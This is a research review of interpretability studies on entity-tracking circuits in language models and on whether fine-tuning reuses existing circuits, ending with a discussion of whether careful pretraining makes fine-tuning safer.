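- Retrieval conditioned rebinding. The model keeps the original pairs, each with its binding ID, and remembers the swap separately. It applies the swap only when a question requires it.

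For a swap of pairs i and j, the second hypothesis changes the ID that the model looks up:

new ID = j if the old ID is i; i if the old ID is j; otherwise the old ID

Box R starts with ID 0 and box S with ID 1. A question about R leads first to ID 0. The swap changes the ID to 1, and the object with ID 1 is the sock.

To compare the hypotheses, they patched in the residual stream from another prompt, either at the full stop after the swap sentence or at the colon after "Answer". If the model had already updated every box by the full stop, patching there should change its answers about all three boxes, but the effect was mostly limited to one. Patching at the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect on all three. The results were similar with five boxes and an extra swap.

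They also found that information about the sock goes straight from its first mention to the last token, while information about the boxes passes through the swap sentence. They treat this as further evidence against a global update, but it is weaker evidence, because a model could update every box's ID as soon as it processes the swap and still retrieve the word "sock" from where it first appeared.

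### The five groups

Oh and Demberg then searched for heads by path patching, working backwards from the output as Prakash and colleagues had done. They looked for five groups instead of four. Run forwards, the circuit works like this:

1. Group E, the binding anchor, writes information about the box at its earlier mention.
2. Group D, the swap position transmitter, reads this and carries it through the swap.
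3. Group C, the position updater, uses the result to attend to the box whose original contents are now the answer.
4. Group B, the dereferencer, reads the updated binding and passes it to Group A's queries.
5. Group A, the answer retriever, attends to "sock" and raises its logit.

The circuit was pruned with the same 1% cutoff and then run alone on 300 new prompts. An answer counted as correct if the right object scored higher than the other objects in the prompt.

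| Model | Whole model | Circuit | Random heads | Heads kept | Heads kept in Group E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 | 1 |

Guessing among three objects would give an accuracy of 0.33, so the random heads do no better than guessing and the circuits do much better. But the circuits are much less confident than the whole models, which accuracy doesn't measure. In Gemma 2 9B, the right object's average lead over the others falls from 8.87 logits in the whole model to 2.76 in the circuit.

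The fifth group is also doubtful. Pruning left it with no heads in two of the four models and only one in a third. Oh and Demberg suggest that other heads may supply its information, or that the residual stream already contains it by the time the model uses it. In Gemma 2 9B, Group D also has only one head, so nearly all of that model's circuit is in Groups A, B and C.

### Which heads decide where to look?

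To test what the groups do, Oh and Demberg copied only the heads' attention patterns between prompts, not their values.

In the pointer experiment, the second prompt lists Box S first, with an egg, and then Box R, with a tree. After the swap, Box R contains the egg, the first object listed. In the original prompt, the answer is the sock, the second object listed. If a group of heads determines which position in the list the model uses, replacing the group's attention pattern with the one from the second prompt should direct the original run to the first object in its own list, the rabbit.

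In Gemma 2 9B, doing this to Group B raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79, which multiplies its odds against any word with an unchanged logit by almost 900. Doing the same to Group A raised the logit of "rabbit" by 2.17. In a control, the second prompt differed only in its objects, with an egg in place of the sock, so the place to attend to was the same. In this case, copying Group B's attention pattern raised the logit of "egg" by only 0.26.

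The 6.79 result is good evidence that the answer depends on where Group B attends. The control adds little evidence, because attention weights can't contain the word "egg" and the original prompt doesn't mention an egg. In the other three models, Oh and Demberg report that patching Group A did raise the logit of "egg", which is hard to explain if they copied only attention weights. Group B again directed the search in two of those models, but not in Llama 3.2 3B.

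### Gemma and Llama models

Group B's heads could find the right pair as in a lookback, by matching a binding ID in the last token's query with the IDs in earlier tokens' keys. Feng and Steinhardt had estimated the direction that separates two IDs, and Oh and Demberg did the same, but in Group B's queries and keys.

They then shifted the query, the keys or both from one ID to another. If the heads match IDs, changing only the query or only the keys should send attention to the wrong pair, while changing both should restore the match and cancel the effect. The table shows how far attention moved towards the wrong pair, measured as the change in the log ratio of attention on the wrong pair to attention on the right one.

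| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as ID matching predicts. Shifting its query multiplies the ratio by about 14, and shifting the keys as well cancels the change. In the Llama models, only shifting the keys has a clear effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma models carry the binding in both queries and keys, while Llama models carry it mainly in keys.

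I think this difference is less certain than it sounds. The effects in Gemma 3 12B are very small, so the clear Gemma pattern comes from only one model. The Llama queries must also carry something that identifies the right pair. The model computes the keys for the list before it reads the question, so the keys are the same whichever box the question names, and Group B can attend to different pairs for different questions only if the queries differ. The estimated direction may have missed that part of the signal, as Oh and Demberg acknowledge in their limitations.

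### Do models keep a running state?

Together, the two studies imply that models mostly go back to the original statements when they reach the question, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of every box as they read. Tang and colleagues tested this directly in Code Llama 13B and Llama-3.1-70B with linear classifiers at the final "the". They trained one set to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether each object was in the query box.

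For objects mentioned in the prompt, classifiers using Code Llama's activations identified the right box less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The classifiers for the query box were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So by the end of the prompt, the model has computed the contents of the query box but has no easily readable record of what the other boxes contain.

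The classifiers could first read all of the box's states at around the same depth in the model. If the model applied the operations one by one after reading the question, earlier layers should contain the box's earlier contents and later layers its final contents. Instead, the model seems to collect the relevant sentences in parallel, which may explain why it does poorly when their order matters.

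Other work also suggests that the information stays where the text states it. *Computation, Not Memory: Chain-of-Thought and State Tracking in LLM Agents* (2026) patched Qwen3-8B at different depths. Up to layer 14, the token that stated the fact had the largest effect. The question's tokens mattered most in layers 16 to 22, and the final token after that.

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to decode object locations from Qwen2.5-7B's activations after each sentence of a story. If Mary picks up a football and walks to the garden, the football is in the garden too, though the text doesn't state this. A linear classifier found the right location only 42% of the time. A decoder that tracked where people were and what they held, then worked out each object's location by a fixed rule, was right 98% of the time. The activations therefore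 contain good information about each event, which the decoder could use to update the locations itself. Liu trained the two decoders on different labels, so this isn't a clean comparison.

The main weakness of all these classifier results is that a model could store the full state in a form a simple classifier can't read. Tang and colleagues also used prompts with no instruction or examples, and with such prompts even the 70B model often gets the contents of a changed box wrong. A model might track the boxes better if the prompt showed in advance what the question would be.

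Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found some evidence of a running state in Gemma 4 26B. They wrote pairs of two-swap histories that differed only in the first swap, so the last sentence was identical but the objects ended up in different places. They then copied the internal states over that last sentence from one history into the other, from layer 8 upwards. If those states contained only the sentence's meaning, the answers shouldn't have changed.

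With three objects, 56% of the answers matched the other history, compared with 16% when Dai and Fan copied the model's own states back in. With four or five objects, the figures were 28–29% and 13%. So the states over the last sentence contain some information about what came before. This could be a partly updated record, or just a trace of the first swap that the model uses when it reads the question. Either way, it doesn't last long, since accuracy with three objects fell from 90% after two swaps to 60% after three and 40% after four.

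When Dai and Fan let the model reason in writing before answering, it restated the starting positions, applied both swaps in order and gave the right answer in 38 of 39 cases, despite the copied states. Current models can usually reason this way, so the failures described here apply mainly to answers given immediately. Drożdż and Heilbron say in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that nobody has tested whether models use these circuits in more natural stories.

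### Could fine-tuning change this?

Training can teach a transformer to combine changes as it reads. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned models on sequences of rearrangements, such as swapping the first and third of five objects. The models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in one layer, then combine those results in the next, so three rounds of combining are enough for eight rearrangements. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements.

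Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently because the boxes prompts name each object that an operation affects, so the model can find it later. The training may matter too, because Li, Guo and Andreas asked for the arrangement after every step, and a model can't learn to give that by working out the arrangement only when a question comes at the end.

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Oh and Demberg compared a circuit before and after fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues came closest by finding that removed objects also become less likely answers in Llama 2 13B, the base model of Code Llama 13B, even when the question is about another box. Code training therefore probably didn't create the removal tag, and it didn't eliminate the tag either. Oh and Demberg tested four instruction-tuned models but not their base versions.

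The put and remove results may still explain why arithmetic training helped Llama-7B when the boxes' contents stayed fixed but barely helped when they changed. If Llama-7B resembles Code Llama, the heads that link a newly added object to its box are mostly different from those that handle the original list. Strengthening the original circuit would then improve the last steps of the search, but it wouldn't provide the right position to search for or help with the removal tag. To test this, researchers could trace the put circuit in Llama-7B and FLoat-7B on prompts with a single put sentence.

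## Does fine-tuning reuse existing circuits in other tasks?

In the other tasks researchers have examined, fine-tuning usually keeps much of the existing circuit and changes how strongly its parts act. Some studies report bigger changes, partly because they count different things as new: attention heads, connections between components, or strengths. The base model's ability probably matters too, since models that start out bad at a task seem to change more.

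### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked with small models whose abilities they had chosen. They built some with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into transformer weights, and trained others from scratch on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. In their main experiment, the model counts how often a letter occurs in a string. They pretrained it mostly on counting the letter a, then fine-tuned it only on counting b.

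The fine-tuning data could contain a shortcut. In some versions, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could go on counting a's and add one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper:

answer after fine-tuning = g(f(string))

Here f is the old ability, counting a's, and g is the wrapper, adding one.

When only one pretraining question in a thousand had been about b, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings that fitted the shortcut. It learned to count b's properly when 30% of the questions had been about b, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings didn't fit the shortcut. So fine-tuning tended to use whatever relevant ability the model already had, even if that ability gave the right answers only by coincidence.

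Jain and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model kept its old ability to count a's. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made it good at counting a's again and worse at its new task. A linear classifier could still predict the number of a's from the model's activations. Retraining the model to count a's took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had learned to count b's from the start.

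They conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying abilities, but this depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The pruning result was clearest at a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth, the classifier sometimes read the old count less accurately.

The length of fine-tuning also matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on a grammar that offers several ways to write each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon almost never produced the missing forms. But when those forms appeared in a text, the models could still use them to predict what came next, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

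The time to suppress a form was proportional to 1 / learning rate, and the time to forget it was proportional to 1 / (learning rate)². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes suppression take ten times as long and forgetting a hundred times as long. That would explain why the gentlest fine-tuning best preserved old abilities in the counting experiments. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

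### New connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier circuit studies used tasks the base model already did well, or fine-tuned it on general data. GPT-2 gets about 98% on the "Mary and John" task before fine-tuning. In such cases the model may have little need for a new mechanism.

They therefore built five kinds of mathematical task that Pythia-1.4B does poorly before fine-tuning: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They used 80% of each dataset for fine-tuning and kept the rest for finding and testing circuits. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on these tasks by 56 to 76 percentage points, while arithmetic training had raised accuracy on the boxes task by 16.

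To find circuits at successive checkpoints, they scored every connection from one component's output to another's input:

score = |(activation on altered prompt − activation on original prompt) · average gradient|

The altered prompt might replace a plus sign with a minus. The gradient, averaged over five steps between the activations for the original and altered prompts, estimates how much a small change in that connection would affect the model's output. Each circuit kept the top 5% of connections and reproduced more than 70% of the model's behaviour at every checkpoint. This was true even before fine-tuning, when most answers were wrong, so a circuit can be faithful to the base model without being able to do arithmetic.

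They then measured how quickly the circuits changed:

change rate = average over checkpoints of (items added or removed ÷ items in the first circuit)

A circuit consists of components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and the connections between them. During fine-tuning, connections changed two to three times as fast as components. Most of the added components were in the middle and later layers, and the changes shrank as training went on. Connections also changed faster than components with full fine-tuning and in two bigger models, the larger of which has 6.7 billion weights.

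Connections were almost bound to change faster than components, although Wang, Hu and colleagues present this as a contrast with the boxes study. A connection is lost when the component at either end drops out. If a tenth of a circuit's components drop out at random, about 19% of its connections are lost too (1 − 0.9²), a ratio of nearly two even if nothing else changes. The components that drop out probably have fewer connections than average, though, so a ratio of two to three likely includes some rewiring among the components that remain.

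The measure also counts a connection twice if it leaves the circuit and comes back. A connection scoring near the 5% cutoff could do this several times without its role changing much.

### Does knowing the circuit help with training?

Better evidence that the changed connections matter comes from a training method based on them, CircuitLoRA. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model once, found the five layers whose connections had changed most, and then fine-tuned again with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. As a control, they gave the same extra rank to five random layers. The table shows accuracy in percent:

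| Task | Base model | Standard LoRA | Five random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, up to 300 | 18.3 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Sequences | 15.7 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

CircuitLoRA trained slightly fewer parameters than standard LoRA here (0.72% of the model's total against 0.88%). Wang, Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.46%, which matches the average difference in percentage points across these five tasks and four more ranges of addition and subtraction. The gain of nearly nine points on sequences raises that average a lot. A larger version of CircuitLoRA beats rank-32 LoRA by only about 1.2 points on average.

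The comparison with random layers suggests that the circuits identified useful layers to train. However, CircuitLoRA also used different learning rates in the selected layers, which may account for some of the gain. It also needs a fine-tuned model to choose the layers, so a fair comparison of compute would include the first round of training.

The same study offers some evidence of reuse between tasks. It combined the circuits for addition and multiplication and compared the result with the circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Of the 100 strongest connections in each, 69 were shared. But the addition and multiplication circuits shared 51, so connections that any arithmetic prompt uses may account for much of this overlap.

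CircuitLoRA reached 65.5% on the two-step problems with layers chosen from the combined circuit, and 67.2% with layers chosen from the two-step circuit itself. Random layers gave 62.3%. The simpler circuits therefore indicated fairly well which layers needed training for the harder task.

### New strengths

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task and got much the same result as the boxes study. The original heads became stronger, and other heads began performing the same functions. On average, the correct name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.55 before training, 6.32 after one pass through the data and 26.83 after 100 passes. Between the first and the hundredth pass, the circuit grew only from 1.92% to 2.68% of the model. The original heads accounted for nearly all of the logit difference after both 25 and 100 passes.

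Some of the heads that seemed new were backup heads. Head 10 of layer 10 normally did little in the original model, but after three passes it regularly copied the right name, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. Arithmetic training may have similarly turned backup heads in FLoat-7B into regular ones, which could explain why the model can still name the correct object half the time without its Value Fetchers.

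Fine-tuning can also change strengths in a harmful direction. Chhabra and colleagues trained the original model on sentences that ended with the wrong name, such as one in which John gave the drink to John. After five passes, the average lead went from 3.55 to −11.06. A head that had copied "Mary" now raised the score of "John" and lowered that of "Mary". The negative heads also reversed and began to lower "John". These changes were mostly in heads already in the circuit, so a list of its heads would look much the same even though the circuit now favored the wrong name.

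Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanism and made it stronger than before. The results were similar on a task where the model must choose a larger number.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in how models respond to misleading hints. In three models, eight heads accounted for 69–92% of the cases in which one of four kinds of hint made the model abandon a correct answer. Most base models already followed such hints when prompts were plain text. In chat format, base models rarely answered correctly in the first place, so assistant training appeared to have created the problem.

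They then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without misleading hints. In chat format, the resulting model gave in to such hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads found in a different fine-tuned version of the same base model undid 54–73% of these errors, while resetting random heads undid at most 3%. This is strong evidence of reuse, because heads found in one fine-tuned model also explained the behaviour of another.

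Later training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to imitate, made the hints more effective in 12 of 13 tests. The exception was a model with 70 billion weights, but its weights had changed 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-weight version, so the result is little evidence about whether size protects a model.

### Does reasoning training add new heads?

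Models that write out long solutions before answering might need components that the base model lacks. To look for them, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems using either supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to imitate written solutions, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded the better of its own solutions. They extracted a circuit every 100 steps and called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

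Supervised fine-tuning added many attention heads to the circuit. About half of them appeared in the first 100 steps, and most stayed to the end. GRPO added far fewer, which joined and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated. A separate model, which DeepSeek trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions, kept about two thirds of the heads in the base model's circuit and added many new ones.

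It is less clear that these heads are new in any strong sense, because Park and colleagues used different texts to find the two circuits. The base model's text began with phrases like "To determine", and the reasoning model's with phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem". Some emergent heads may therefore only help produce a different style of opening.

Researchers tested the emergent heads by setting the outputs of five to ten of them to zero. In DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight model, this lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. On the 2025 AIME, the model solved three fewer problems. But in the 7-billion-weight version, removing emergent heads raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

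Removing about ten of the heads that supervised fine-tuning had added lowered scores much more, often to near zero. This doesn't prove that the heads are specialised for reasoning, because removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions in DeepSeek's smaller model also brought every mathematics and science score to zero.

Other experiments suggest that some emergent heads were already active in the base model. Park and colleagues took heads that had emerged early in GRPO training and halved the outputs of the same heads in the base model. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its score on MATH rose from 56 to 63. Neither score would have changed if the heads had been inactive.

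Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuit than supervised fine-tuning did, by 15.8 percentage points when each method was at its best score on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning concentrated the new behaviour in a few very important heads, while reinforcement learning spread smaller changes over many heads.

But reinforcement learning sometimes makes many changes. In Llama-3.2-1B, which is weaker at mathematics than the Qwen model, GRPO added many more heads to the circuit after step 500. Park and colleagues suggest that GRPO had to build basic skills in Llama, whereas it could refine existing ones in Qwen.

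### Learning a particular algorithm

Li, Guo and Andreas went furthest towards teaching a model something new. They trained models for 20 passes over a million sequences of 100 rearrangements each. The models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements layer by layer, though some first checked whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

The base model affected which algorithm appeared. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the first algorithm, while those starting from random weights tended to learn the second. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two whether or not they were pretrained, and sometimes the order of the training data alone decided the outcome. Briefly training pretrained Pythia models to predict odd or even also switched them to the second algorithm.

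So pretraining can make a model more likely to learn one solution, even if the pretrained model doesn't contain that solution in finished form. Models that started from random weights also learned these algorithms, which means enough direct training can build a mechanism where none existed. Li, Guo and Andreas didn't search the pretrained models for an earlier version of either algorithm, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuned models reused.

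### How much do the studies really disagree?

The table compares how good the base models were at the start, what each study measured, and what it found:

| Study | Base model at the start | What it measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | fairly good (66%) | heads and their roles | old heads mostly kept, others added |
| Chhabra and colleagues | very good | heads and strengths | old heads much stronger, a few added |
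| Wang, Hu and colleagues | poor (16–40% on the main tasks) | components and connections | components mostly kept, connections changed more |
| Park and colleagues | varied | heads | many added by imitation, fewer by GRPO in Qwen |
| Li, Guo and Andreas | untrained on the task | algorithms | one of two algorithms learned |

Much of the contrast between the first and third rows comes from what the researchers counted. Both studies found that most of the original components remained. Prakash and colleagues compared the wiring between whole groups of heads, which would look the same even if many individual connections had changed. Goat-7B's circuit lacks a quarter of the heads in Llama-7B's. If the missing heads had a typical number of connections, about 44% of the connections among the original heads were lost with them. The boxes circuit might therefore also look substantially new if measured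 by its connections.

A model's ability before fine-tuning explains some of the remaining difference. The clearest evidence comes from the counting experiments, where Jain and colleagues varied how often pretraining included questions about b and found that fine-tuning produced either a shortcut or a proper count, depending on that frequency. The difference between Qwen and Llama under GRPO also supports this, but those models differ in much more than mathematical ability.

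Low accuracy also doesn't prove that a base model lacks the relevant mechanism. Wang, Hu and colleagues raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication and division from 39.8% to 90% with their smallest version of LoRA, which trained only 0.11% as many parameters as the model contains. Perhaps Pythia already had much of what it needed and used it badly. Their addition tasks would allow a better test, because base accuracy falls from 46.9% for numbers up to 100 to 9.9% for numbers up to 500. If starting ability matters, fine-tuning should change the circuit more on tasks with larger numbers.

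### Does a carefully built base model make fine-tuning safer?

Prakash and colleagues concluded from their result that if fine-tuning mostly strengthens what a base model already has, building the base model carefully should reduce the risk that fine-tuning introduces harmful behaviour.

The hint experiments partly support the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing circuits. Two hundred harmless examples were enough to make a model follow misleading hints in chat because the attention heads responsible already existed. A base model without that tendency might not have learned it so easily. Later training also affected the result. Meta's assistant, built on the same base model, was less influenced by hints than the one trained with reinforcement learning in this study.

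The "Mary and John" experiments are evidence against another assumption behind the inference, that harmful behaviour requires harmful components. GPT-2's name-copying heads were useful and harmless until a few passes of fine-tuning on bad data made them copy the wrong name. The base model's developers could not have removed this risk without also removing the model's ability to copy names.

Jain and colleagues ran something close to a direct test, using small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists, which stood in for an unwanted behaviour. They pretrained another on stories without any twists. Then they trained both to write twists and used a classifier to count them:

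| Training steps | Twists suppressed by fine-tuning | No twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The model still learned twists when they were left out of pretraining, but more slowly. The other column shows the risk of relying on fine-tuning to remove a behaviour, since most of the behaviour came back within 30 steps. Jain and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose could undo a model's safety training in the same way.

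A carefully built base model therefore probably offers some protection against brief fine-tuning that isn't meant to cause harm, but much less against prolonged training on bad data. Developers would still need to test the fine-tuned model's behaviour, not just check that it uses the same heads as before, because GPT-2 gave the wrong name with mostly the same heads that had given the right one.
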